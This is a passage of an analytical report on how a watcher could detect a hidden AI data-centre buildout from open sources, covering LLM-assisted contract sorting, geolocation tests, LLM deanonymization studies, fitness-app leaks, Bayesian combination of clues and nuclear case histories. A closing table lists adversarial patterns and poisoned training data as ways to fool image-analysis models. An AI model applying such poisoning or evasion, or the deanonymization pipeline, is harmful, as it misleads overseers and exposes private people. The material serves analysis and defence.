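McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) describe the sorting in more detail in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They looked for contract awards containing any of several hundred Chinese keywords, then classified each one twice, once by the words in its title and once with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. When the two results disagreed, a person decided. The team also checked part of the model's work by hand and judged it accurate. But comparing the two results could miss errors that both methods made. Notices with none of the keywords never reached the model,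 so the search would have missed a weapons laboratory that an army described as "office renovation".

The result was 2,857 awards to 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 contracts with a published value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That is less than the price of one server with eight H100 chips. Filling a 100-megawatt site with such servers would cost about $2.1 billion, four times the contracts' combined value.

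Neither collection includes classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. The PLA published its requests partly to attract companies that had never worked with it, so the studies mostly show what an army is willing to advertise. A leader could buy the servers for a hidden site without advertising anything.

The requests have also disappeared from the web since CSET collected them, so a watcher that hadn't saved copies could no longer do this study. Readers can't easily check it, because Probasco and colleagues leave out references to individual documents and invite readers to contact them instead.

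### Locating a photograph

In June 2025, Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from open sources, tested whether language models could tell where a photograph was taken. Its researchers gave 20 models 25 of their own holiday photos, from every continent, and compared the models' answers with those of Google Lens, an image-search tool. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models slightly outperformed Google Lens and the rest did worse.

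Two months later Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models, dropping five photos it had since published and scoring each answer from 0 to 10. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode came first and was the only model to place a beach hotel with a Ferris wheel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk. Many older models had picked Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, while two versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France.

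GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, which had won in June but which OpenAI had since withdrawn. A watcher therefore has to retest its tools after every update. These results are more than a year old, and today's models may do much better. The test used 20 photos, so one lucky guess counts for 5% of it.

Bellingcat compared the models with software, not with people. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, likened the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one (quoted in Willison, 2025). The job is the same but quicker, and somebody still has to check the result, because most of the models invented an answer at some point and even the best sometimes gave a wrong location with confidence. In a harder test by Columbia Journalism Review, Perplexity Pro correctly identified the place, date and photographer for one of ten pictures.

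Holiday photos probably contain more clues than a picture from inside a secret data hall. But if the watcher already has a list of suspicious sites from satellite images, it doesn't have to search the whole world. It only needs to find which of those sites has the same fence, hill and water tower as the photograph. An analyst can check the match by eye, using the model's stated reasons to decide which details to look at. *GeoRC* (2026) is a benchmark for such chains of reasoning.

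### Putting a name to an account

An engineer may complain on an anonymous forum about the pumps in an unnamed data hall. If the watcher can link the account to a public CV, it may learn the employer and the town.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models make such links. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an agent with web search a description of each person based on their posts. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name for the rest, so nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

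A second experiment started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts:

1. A model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, such as jobs and interests.
2. Software turned the summaries into lists of numbers and picked the 100 accounts most similar to each profile.
3. One model chose the best match or none, and a stronger model compared the pair more carefully.
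4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the researchers kept only matches above a threshold.

Raising the threshold makes the remaining matches more reliable but loses some correct ones.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, without language models | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search only (steps 1 and 2) | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

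More candidates made the task harder, but only gradually. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 45% with a million.

The test was easier than a watcher's task in two ways. People who link their CVs to their accounts aren't trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, and every person in these experiments had a correct match. A watcher might run the agent on 10,000 accounts when only 100 of the owners can be identified. If the agent names 67% of those 100 correctly and gives a wrong name for 7.4% of all accounts, as in the first experiment, the watcher gets 67 right names and about 740 wrong ones. A stricter threshold would help, but anyone who acts on such a list without checking it will mostly accuse the wrong people.

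People who post little are much harder to identify. When the researchers matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, at 90% precision they correctly linked 3% of those whose two profiles shared one film and 48% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agent does in minutes what could take a human investigator hours. They think it uses the same clues that a skilled person would notice, so its main advantage is lower cost. That could matter a great deal for checking the 150,000 construction sites that a satellite search of the hypothetical country might find. If looking up a building cost as much as looking up a person, an agent could check them all for $150,000 to $600,000, while one person spending an hour on each would need about 75 years.

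The agent may be less reliable at this than at naming forum users, because an investigation combines several steps. If each of four steps is right 90% of the time, all four are right only about 66% of the time. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* describes weak evaluation as a structural problem in this field and points to a tension between benchmarks and real investigative work.

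### Gyms, headquarters and running routes

Iran damaged at least 20 American military sites in the Middle East in 2026. Vandermeersch (2026), in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, examined four of the largest for Bellingcat. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, Google Maps labelled the main headquarters and a gym, and Iranian strikes destroyed both. Anyone could tell from the gym's reviews when it was busiest.

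To check the headquarters label, Vandermeersch found a photograph, published by the US military, of soldiers posing in front of the building, and matched its flagpoles and layout to the satellite image. In an interview with The World, he said maps also showed where air force pilots slept. Soldiers wrote many of the reviews, and contractors probably wrote others.

The bases weren't secret, and Iran had other intelligence, including satellite images from Russia. Experts told Bellingcat only that the labels could have helped Iran choose targets, and Iran also hit a communications centre that had no label. The case does show how online traces can help identify the purpose of a building that satellites have already photographed. For example, a worker's review of the canteen could make a chip plant or a missile factory easier to recognise than an image of its roof would. The case doesn't show that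 a watcher could find an unknown site this way.

Running apps have exposed unknown sites. In 2018 an Australian analyst, Nathan Ruser, noticed that a public map of activity on the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of American bases. The bases stood out because few local people wore fitness trackers, whereas American and European cities were a blur of activity (Fortune, 2018). Slayton (2026) reports in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* that the map revealed a previously unknown American base in Niger. A leader's site in a remote desert might stand out in the same way, but one on the edge of a city probably wouldn't.

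### A dataset of warships

In August 2023, researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found a dataset called *Zhousidun*, or "Zeus's Shield", on a website where people share training data. It contained 608 images of American and allied warships, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers. Academic datasets usually label whole ships, so this one suggested somebody wanted a model to pick out the parts that matter in an attack.

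Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, trained a common object detector on the images to estimate what the dataset's makers could do with it. On the dataset's own test images, the detector scored 0.926 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision. They then tried it on computer-generated views of a destroyer at sea:

| Test | Combined score | Recall | Precision |
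|---|---|---|---|
| All views of the generated ship | 0.45 | 26% | 87% |
| Views from almost directly above, as from a satellite | 0.34 | 18% | 92% |

The detector missed most of the radars and launchers, though it was usually right when it flagged one. Gupta and colleagues doubt that any military would use a model this weak, but consider the dataset a good starting point for a better one.

The evidence about who made the dataset is much weaker. The account name pointed to ShanghaiTech University, and the researchers suspect that somebody published it by accident. They say its maker could have been a navy scientist, a university researcher or a student hoping to impress employers. So an outsider could measure quite precisely what the data was good for without knowing whether a military programme existed. A watcher that reported "China is training AI to target American destroyers" would have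 gone well beyond the evidence.

### Leaving fewer traces

The simplest countermeasure is to forbid people to post. After the Strava map appeared, the Pentagon banned its personnel from using location features in sensitive areas. Eight years later, according to Slayton, Sky News found more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites in the American command area covering the Middle East. Troops at an air base in Jordan stopped posting runs in March 2026, early in the war, and started again in April. Layton reports for the British broadcaster LBC that nearly 520 people logged workouts at British bases, including one whom reporters traced to a particular nuclear submarine.

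Bans may work better elsewhere. Vandermeersch told The World that when he looked at other countries' sensitive bases, he found almost nothing online about some of them. A leader could also make its workers hand in their phones, which would remove both the temptation to post and the location data. If workers keep their phones, apps can reveal where they are even if they never post. The Express Tribune reports that journalists used billions of coordinates from a data broker to follow people at or around 11 American military and intelligence sites in Germany.

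Fewer people also means fewer mistakes. Suppose each worker has a 1% chance per year of posting something that gives a site away, independently of the others. The chance of a year without a slip is then

0.99^*n*

where *n* is the number of workers. With 500 workers it is 0.7%, and with 50 it is 61%. Stricter discipline that lowered each person's risk to 0.1% would help a site of 500 people about as much as cutting the staff to 50. A leader with 20 sites would need both, and even then, with 50 people at each, it would have only a 37% chance of getting through a year without a slip. A watcher would still have to notice the slip and understand it.

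Better AI might let the leader cut its staff that far. It could replace many of the researchers, buyers and administrators whose papers, tenders and CVs would otherwise give clues. Builders and electricians would be harder to replace, and they start work early in the project, when a warning is most useful.

The leader can also divide the work so that each person knows very little, and recruit through contractors with bland job advertisements. This hides a site's purpose better than its location. An electrician who doesn't know what a hall is for can still post a photograph of it, and a watcher who collects enough such posts may work out its purpose. But bland advertisements look like thousands of others, so an agent that flags every cluster of vacancies for electricians will mostly find hospitals, warehouses and ordinary data centres.

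### Planted and mass-generated text

A leader could add many false traces instead of hiding its real ones, which would then be harder to pick out. Language models make it easy to write thousands of job advertisements, local news stories and forum posts about factories that don't exist.

Online services may readily accept such material. GIJN describes a Strava user called "Kevin D" who seemed to have run on 30 Israeli military bases within four days in 2024. The runs were fake, apparently meant to expose the profiles of soldiers who had exercised in the same places. They also show that a route on a fitness app is weak evidence that anyone was there.

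False text can also end up in language models' answers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some of NewsGuard's questions were leading or malicious, which probably raised the figure. Later that year, a study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a much lower rate. Of the answers they collected, 5% repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to websites linked to it.

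Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of these references to gaps in reliable coverage rather than to successful manipulation of the models. This is less reassuring for a watcher than for an ordinary reader. Thousands of good sources cover a famous war, which crowd out the false ones, but a hidden factory in a remote valley has no honest coverage. If the leader publishes 50 invented articles about a fertiliser plant there, an agent may find nothing else.

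Source checking can undo some of the damage. An analyst traces each claim back to whoever published it first and asks how that person could have known. If all 50 articles repeat one press release, the analyst has only one source. Dates help too, since a permit or photograph that someone archived years before the project began is unlikely to be part of the deception. Gupta and colleagues traced most of Zhousidun's ground-level photographs to the media and military websites that first published them, but this didn't show who had collected the images or why.

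An agent can do much of the tracing by grouping near-identical texts, finding the earliest copy and listing the accounts that spread it. But a false tender on a genuine government website would pass these checks, because they only show where a text came from, and here the government itself is lying. The watcher then needs evidence from outside the leader's control, such as a satellite image of the valley, though that could be faked too.

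## Combining weak clues into a judgement

A satellite image, a customs record and a few job advertisements may each make the same building look slightly suspicious. The watcher has to work out how suspicious the building looks given all of them, then decide whether that is enough to act on. The watcher can combine the clues using Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

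Let *H* be the claim that a site belongs to a hidden buildout, and *E* a piece of evidence about it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility once the watcher has seen the evidence:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(not H given E) = P(E given not H) × P(not H) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), which is usually the hardest part to estimate. What remains is a simple rule about odds:

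new odds = old odds × P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not H)

The last part, P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not H), is the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how much more probable the evidence is if a hidden site exists than if it does not. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of a hidden site unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Suppose the watcher has a shortlist of 100 sites and expects one of them to be real. Each site starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The watcher then learns three things about one of them:

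- A satellite image shows heavy cooling equipment behind a double fence. The chance of this is 0.9 if the site is real and 0.09 if it is not, so the ratio is 10.
- The company at that address has imported specialised pumps, which is three times as likely if the site is real.
- The company has advertised for engineers to run equipment around the clock, which is twice as likely if the site is real.

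| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Image (×10) | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| Image and imports (×3) | 30 to 99 | 23% |
| Image, imports and hiring (×2) | 60 to 99 | 38% |

Three modest clues have raised the probability that the site is part of a hidden effort from 1% to 38%, so it is still more likely to be innocent. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If only one site in 10,000 were part of such an effort, the same clues would raise the probability to just 0.6%.

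Failing to find a clue is also evidence, which software loses if it records only the clues it finds. If the image had shown no such equipment, the ratio would have been 0.1 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.11, and the probability would have dropped from 1% to about 0.1%.

To set the ratios, the watcher can measure how often innocent factories have double fences and heavy cooling, but it has to use judgement for the 0.9, for the same reason it does for recall on hidden sites. It therefore makes sense to try a range. If the image ratio could be anything from 5 to 20, the final probability could be anything from 23% to 55%.

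### Counting the same clue twice

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent both among real sites and among innocent ones. The pumps and the job advertisements may well not be independent.

Suppose 40% of real sites advertise for such engineers and 20% of innocent ones do, which gives the ratio of 2. But a dairy that opens a new plant also imports pumps and hires people to run them. If 40% of both the real and the innocent sites that import pumps advertise, the advertisement adds nothing once the watcher knows about the pumps. Its ratio is then 1, and the probability should stay at 23%. A watcher who raised it to 38% would be *double counting* the evidence.

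A shared origin has the same effect, as with the 50 articles copied from one press release. It is harder to spot when the sources are of different kinds, such as a news story and a business database that relied on that story.

Automated fusion, in which software combines many streams of data into a single score, makes it harder to notice when repeated clues have been counted as independent. Ten clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds by 1,024 if they are independent, but only by 2 if they are copies of one another. An analyst who sees only "97% suspicious" can't tell whether the clues were independent. The software may also create the repetition itself. If a language model has just read that a building is a weapons plant, it may be more likely to describe an ordinary vent in the satellite image as part of one, and the program then counts that description as a second clue.

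As with the two filters in the satellite search, combining sources works best when they rest on different evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) describe how the organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by combining data on ground vibrations, low-frequency sound in the air, sound in the oceans and radioactive particles. An earthquake can shake the ground much as a bomb does, but it doesn't release fresh fission products.

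A watcher can get some of the same protection by recording where each clue came from and giving all the clues from the same source a single ratio. It can have separate people or models assess the image and the paperwork before either sees the other's answer. It can also check its old scores. If far fewer than 40% of the sites it rated at 40% turned out to be real, it has probably been counting some evidence twice.

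### How sure to be before raising the alarm

Whether 38% is enough depends on what the watcher stands to lose. Let *p* be the probability that the site is real, *M* the cost of missing a real buildout and *F* the cost of a false accusation. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M, and accusing the leader has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Accusing is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

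If missing a buildout is twice as bad as making a false accusation, the threshold for accusing is a probability of one third. The watcher in the example would accuse the leader at 38% and stay silent at 23%, so counting one job advertisement twice would have been enough to cause an accusation.

Different watchers will choose different thresholds. A government that responds by quietly speeding up its own chip programme loses little if it is wrong. If missing a buildout would harm it 19 times as much as a false alarm, it should act once the probability of a buildout reaches 5%. A research group that wrongly names a company may lose its reputation, and if that is nine times as bad as missing the site, it should wait for 90%. A false alarm also makes people less likely to believe the next one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, makes this point about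 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

The IAEA has had to choose how much doubt to accept. Its inspectors measure a random sample of containers, and Baker reports that the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Greater certainty requires many more measurements. If someone had taken material from one container in ten, inspectors would have to measure 22 containers at random for a 90% chance of including at least one of those affected, 29 for 95%, and 44 for 99%.

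Mathematics can't determine how much doubt a government should tolerate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers came from political judgements, rather than from seismologists, about how much of that doubt to accept.

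### When to buy another image

The watcher can often do better by looking again than by accusing or staying silent. Suppose the probability of a hidden buildout is 23%, a false accusation does 100 units of harm, and a missed buildout does 200. A sharper image would show something incriminating at 80% of real sites and 10% of innocent ones. A positive result would raise the probability to 71%, and a negative one would lower it to 6%.

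| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accuse now | 77 |
| Stay silent | 47 |
| Buy the image and accuse only if it is positive | 17, plus the price of the image |

The image is worth buying if it costs less than about 30 units. Even a sharp image costs at most several thousand dollars, so this would be an easy decision for most governments.

But the same image would not have been worth buying at the start. The probability was then 1%, and a positive result would have raised it only to about 7%. That is far below the one-third threshold, so the watcher would have stayed silent whatever the image showed. Information has value only if some possible result would change the decision, now or after further checks.

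A better image may also come too late. If clouds or a busy satellite delay it until the leader has finished building, the watcher will have what Daley calls "information, not a warning".

### Four secret nuclear programmes

The probabilities in the example are invented, and nobody has a record of hidden AI buildouts that would provide better ones. The closest substitute is the search for secret nuclear programmes. According to Baker, seven states without nuclear weapons pursued them while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids this. The IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Still, all seven programmes were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

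**Iraq.** After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began secretly enriching uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that other countries had long considered obsolete. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre but saw only what Iraq had declared. The secret lasted about nine years, until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. A defector described the calutrons, and inspectors then photographed trucks carrying parts of them away. American aircraft had already bombed the main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, without their commanders knowing what it was. Journalists and customs officers had exposed some of Iraq's suspicious purchases, so the public knew it probably wanted a bomb, but open sources had not revealed the plants.

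**Iran.** In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. How the group learned this remains disputed, and some accounts credit a foreign intelligence service. The group described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel, but that December the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images of both sites and concluded that Natanz was probably for enriching uranium. IAEA inspectors confirmed this when they visited in February 2003. The warning came very late for the programme as a whole, after about 17 years of secret enrichment work, but fairly early for its most important plant, which was only about two years into construction and had not started production.

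Syria started building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't determine its purpose, partly because false walls and a roof hid the reactor's distinctive shape. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, reportedly by copying them from a Syrian official's computer. They showed a reactor much like North Korea's. Israel bombed the reactor that September, shortly before it could have started operating. Researchers identified the site in commercial images only after the attack, when they knew roughly where to look.

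American satellites photographed North Korea's Yongbyon reactor during its construction in the 1980s, so its location was soon known. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from the site and found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Uranium enrichment was harder to detect. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the visiting American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, apparently installed within the previous 19 months. Satellites had photographed the building many times, but its contents surprised outside analysts. After Hecker described the plant, researchers could follow it in commercial satellite images, and in 2013 they saw that the building had doubled in size.

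In all four countries, it was easier to detect a building than to learn what it was for. Satellites photographed Tarmiya, the Syrian reactor and the centrifuge hall before outsiders understood their purpose, which they learned from a defector, stolen photographs and an invited visitor, respectively. Open sources were most useful in Iran, where anyone could use them to check an exile group's claim, part of which turned out to be wrong.

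### How far the nuclear record can guide a watcher

These delays can't be applied directly to AI. High-resolution commercial images only became available around 2000, so the Iraqi case is weak evidence of what open sources could do today. On the other hand, uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which, as Baker notes, makes them easier to track than most materials. AI chips give off only heat, and millions of identical chips are in legitimate use.

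Using AI to design a new weapon inside a data centre may be more like assembling a nuclear weapon than producing the material for it. Allison and Herzog point out that a state can assemble a nuclear weapon in small laboratories or scattered facilities, so inspectors have concentrated on the larger plants that produce the material. Design work inside a data centre would be similarly hard to observe.

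The record also leaves out every programme that nobody has discovered. Outsiders or the states themselves have, by definition, revealed every secret programme the public knows about, and this would be true even if ten others were still hidden. South Africa's programme might never have entered the record. The country secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but only admitted to having had them in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected it of seeking a bomb, but the full story depended on that admission.

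Stronger inspections have a better record, but it covers too few cases to show that they are reliable. Since the late 1990s, many states have accepted an additional agreement that lets the IAEA visit undeclared places. Baker finds no known major failure under these rules, but only one known case, Iran, of a state pursuing weapons while they applied. With a single case, a system that had a 50% chance of catching each cheat would still have a perfect record half the time. Baker also concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for finding undeclared sites, so even this system depends on governments' secrets.

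Allison and Herzog add that detection has tended to improve after a crisis, as it did after the discoveries in Iraq. Watchers who waited for a similar shock before learning to search for AI buildouts might miss the first buildout. Their mathematical model of this race is relevant to the wider question of which side gains more from AI.

### Do better machines make human sources more valuable?

Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that AI will make spies more important. Thomas Mulligan is a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, and his essay appeared in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, though he speaks only for himself. He has three reasons:

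- AI makes technical intelligence cheap, so every serious state will have it and only harder-to-get information will give an advantage. He compares this to betting on horses, where statistical models once made a few gamblers rich but now give no edge because everyone has them.
- AI will flood the world with false information, and a trusted person can help sort it. If an adversary generated ten fake phone calls for every genuine one, only one intercepted call in 11 would be real, but an agent might know which calls had taken place.
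- AI may make electronic messages easier to fake or intercept. Old methods such as leaving a package at an agreed spot would then become more useful.

He also expects that some secrets will remain out of reach of machines, including leaders' intentions and information on computers with no outside connection.

The horse-racing comparison doesn't fit a watcher very well. Gamblers compete for a fixed pool of money, so a tip loses its value once everyone has it. A satellite image that exposes a hidden factory is just as useful if ten other countries have bought it, and it may be more useful because they can all confirm what it shows.

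The nuclear cases give more support to the argument about unreachable secrets. Iraq's defector explained machines that inspectors had missed for years, and Hecker learned more from one visit than outsiders had from many satellite images. But Hecker was not a spy, and no spy collected the laboratory samples from Yongbyon. The Syrian photographs may have come from a computer rather than a spy, and it is unclear who first told Iran's opposition about Natanz. Agencies rarely reveal their successful agents, so the public record probably understates what spies contributed. Still, the record suggests that the watcher needs access to the inside of a building, and a spy is only one way to get it.

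Human sources have also caused serious false alarms. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the American government used his story to argue for invading in 2003. He later admitted that he had made it up. American analysts had believed that other informants confirmed his account, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator, so the confirmation was much weaker than it seemed.

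Mulligan acknowledges that AI will make such people harder to catch. An agent could give a language model the names of colleagues, the structure of an office and his own past reports, and receive plausible new secrets to sell. Bayes' rule shows how much this could weaken a tip as evidence. Suppose a watcher has a 10% chance of receiving a tip about a site if it is real and a 0.5% chance if it is innocent, so that a tip is 20 times as likely for a real site. Now suppose AI-assisted fabricators, who know nothing about the site, add one percentage point to both chances. The ratio falls to 11 ÷ 1.5, or about 7. A tip would still be stronger evidence than the pumps, but only about a third as strong as before.

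The supply of good human sources may also shrink. Mulligan says a security service could use AI to search years of camera footage for the moment a foreign officer met an agent. He thinks such surveillance has limits, because people in a city drop paper cups all the time and very few of the cups contain a message. Whoever has the best AI would still be unusually dangerous to spy on. Human sources could therefore become both more valuable and scarcer, and Mulligan accepts that this is consistent with his argument.

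A whistleblower, a former employee or a local resident can play the role for an open-source group that an agent plays for an intelligence service. Such a person can identify a building that the group could not explain. The group should then check the source as it would for any online claim, and work out what the satellite images should show if the story is true.

### A building site near Beijing

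In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. The site covered some 1,500 acres (six square kilometres) and had about 100 cranes. People disagree about its purpose, but nobody seriously disputes that it exists or that it is very large.

Global Construction Review's *China building ‘doomsday fortress’ 10 times bigger than Pentagon* repeats the most confident interpretation of the site. A former American intelligence official said its size and partly buried structures suggested a replacement for China's Cold War command centre in the nearby Western Hills. Another unnamed source said it could only be a bunker for fighting a nuclear war. Asia Times quotes Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank, who thought it looked more like an administrative centre or a large training base.

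Likelihood ratios show why people could look at the same images and disagree. The site has guards and signs forbidding photography, but a military training base would probably have both, so their ratio for a bunker over a training base is close to 1, however sinister they look. The cranes mostly show that the project is big. Deep excavation is better evidence for a bunker, although large offices have basements too. If 90% of command bunkers and 40% of other military complexes of this size had excavations this deep, the ratio would be just over 2.

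The age of the Western Hills centre gives China a plausible reason to replace it, so a bunker somewhere on the site seems more likely than not. Hsu could still be right, since six square kilometres could hold offices, training grounds and a bunker. The published evidence doesn't support the claim that the site could serve only one purpose.

The many news stories about the complex add little to that evidence, because most of them retell the Financial Times article. A program that gave five such stories a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 243 instead of 3. Retellings can also leave out doubts. AsiaNews' *A military command centre 10 times larger than the Pentagon* (2025) quotes Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, as beginning his assessment with "If confirmed". Al Jazeera's *مدينة عسكرية قرب بكين.. صور ترصد توسع مجمع قيادي صيني ضخم* (2026) reports him as saying,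 without that condition, that the images show deep pits and tunnels for fortified bunkers.

Al Jazeera's newer images show that between January and April 2026, builders roofed several of the central blocks and the number of cranes dropped noticeably. These changes show that construction is progressing, but the roofs hide the excavations and internal layout that would help an analyst tell a bunker from an office. The older images may therefore still be better evidence of what the site is for.

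The uncertainty allows for more ambitious theories. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Atlantic Council researcher Joe Webster suggests that the complex could hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). A military headquarters would explain the heavy security, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. Webster says he found no public evidence of large-scale computing there, and that his check was preliminary and not a specialist's. He adds that China would try to conceal such evidence.

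That last point explains why the evidence might be missing, but it can't make the theory more probable. If the concealment were perfect, the watcher would see no sign of a data centre whether or not one existed, so the ratio would be 1. If the concealment were imperfect, finding nothing would count slightly against the theory. An analyst could start testing the theory by checking the electricity supply, because a training centre of the size Webster imagines would need hundreds of megawatts, far more than offices and a bunker are likely to use.

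## Camouflage, decoys and fake images

The calculations so far assume that the leader does not interfere with the evidence. A leader that expected a search could bury its sites, disguise them, surround them with decoys, or tamper with the images and the software that analyzes them. States have long experience with the physical methods. Fooling image-analysis software is much newer, and most of the evidence about it comes from laboratories.

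| Method | How it works | Tried on real objects seen from above? |
|---|---|---|
| Burial and cover | Keeps the activity out of sight | Yes, by many states |
| Disguise as ordinary industry | Gives a visible building an innocent explanation | Yes, by states |
| Decoys | Give the watcher false sites to check | Yes, in war |
| Adversarial patterns | Make software misread something a person can still recognise | Yes, on cars from 40 to 60 metres up |
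| Poisoned training data | Teaches a model to ignore a chosen target | No known case |
| Synthetic images | Show something that was never there | No object needed |

### Burial and cover

A roof over a cooling yard hides the fans that Epoch AI counts, and a tunnel hides almost everything. But builders usually have to work in the open before the cover is finished. Noon Post reports that after the strikes of 2025 and 2026, Iran buried tunnel entrances at nuclear and missile sites and put concrete barriers over some of them, and that satellites photographed the work. Older images would still have shown where the entrances were.

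Digging also produces rock that the builders have to dump. If a 10-megawatt data hall of 2,000 square metres were six metres high, they would remove 12,000 cubic metres of solid rock. Broken rock takes up roughly half as much space again, so they would have to dump about 18,000 cubic metres. A 100-megawatt hall would produce ten times as much, enough to cover 25 football pitches a metre deep, not counting rock from the access tunnels.

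A leader could avoid most of this by using an old mine. Watchers could respond by keeping a list of old mines and checking them for new roads and power lines. A buried data centre also has to release as much heat as one on the surface, through vents, cooling towers or a nearby river.

Cover has been better at hiding purposes than at hiding places, as with the Syrian reactor.

### The digging at Behjatabad

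In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, the group that published images of Natanz in 2002, described an underground complex under construction near Behjatabad in central Iran. The complex is 62 kilometres from the Isfahan nuclear site and the same distance from Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. Ben Tzion Macales, an Israeli open-source researcher, identified it first.

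The satellite company Vantor went back through free Sentinel-2 images and dated the work:

- 7–12 December 2025: builders clear land for the entrance area
- 11 January 2026: a road leads towards the future tunnels
- 3 April: work starts at the eastern tunnels
- 28 April: a pile of excavated rock is visible
- 12 June: a second group of tunnels begins to appear

A sharper image from 24 November shows several checkpoints, at least four tunnel entrances and what is probably an explosives store, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Builds New Huge Underground Facility Between Isfahan and Natanz*. An outer barrier under construction would enclose about 50 square kilometres, or fifty squares on the map of the hypothetical country.

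The institute still called the site's function "not clear". It thought missiles or other major weapons were possible and could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Israel National News' *Satellite images reveal mysterious facility in Iran* reports that the researcher Sam Lair found similarities between the site's layout and known Iranian missile bases. He suggested the site might be a new missile base, but wanted to see what else Iran built there before deciding.

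Lair's comparison seems to be the best public evidence about the site's purpose, because almost any valuable site could have fences, checkpoints and fast digging. If 60% of missile bases and 20% of underground nuclear plants had such a layout, the likelihood ratio in favour of a missile base would be 3. That assumes Iran isn't trying to mislead anyone, because a state that knows how analysts compare layouts could give a nuclear plant the entrances of a missile base.

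Burial did not hide the site itself. Free images showed the clearing in December 2025, almost a year before the institute published its analysis. Software that flagged new clearings every week might have detected it most of a year earlier. But in December the site was just a patch of cleared ground, and its flag would have been one of thousands.

### Disguise as ordinary industry

In the late 1990s Iran began testing centrifuges at Kalaye Electric in Tehran, a company that presented itself as a watch factory. The building's exterior showed no sign of the work. When inspectors asked to take samples in 2003, Iran delayed them and renovated the building first, but the samples still contained traces of enriched uranium.

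An open-source watcher can't take samples inside a building, so it can only check whether the cover story fits the business's other traces, such as its electricity supply, deliveries, parking and job advertisements. For example, a 100-megawatt power draw would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the building is a warehouse.

This check is weakest for a data centre. A leader could do its secret computing in a known data centre without having to change the outside of the building. A weapons plant inside a car factory would be almost as hard to recognise if it used similar materials and a similar number of workers.

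### Decoys

Decoys have worked well in war. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Nobody outside Ukraine has confirmed the number, but the trick could work because the Russians had to decide within minutes, from drone footage, whether to fire at a launcher that might soon drive away.

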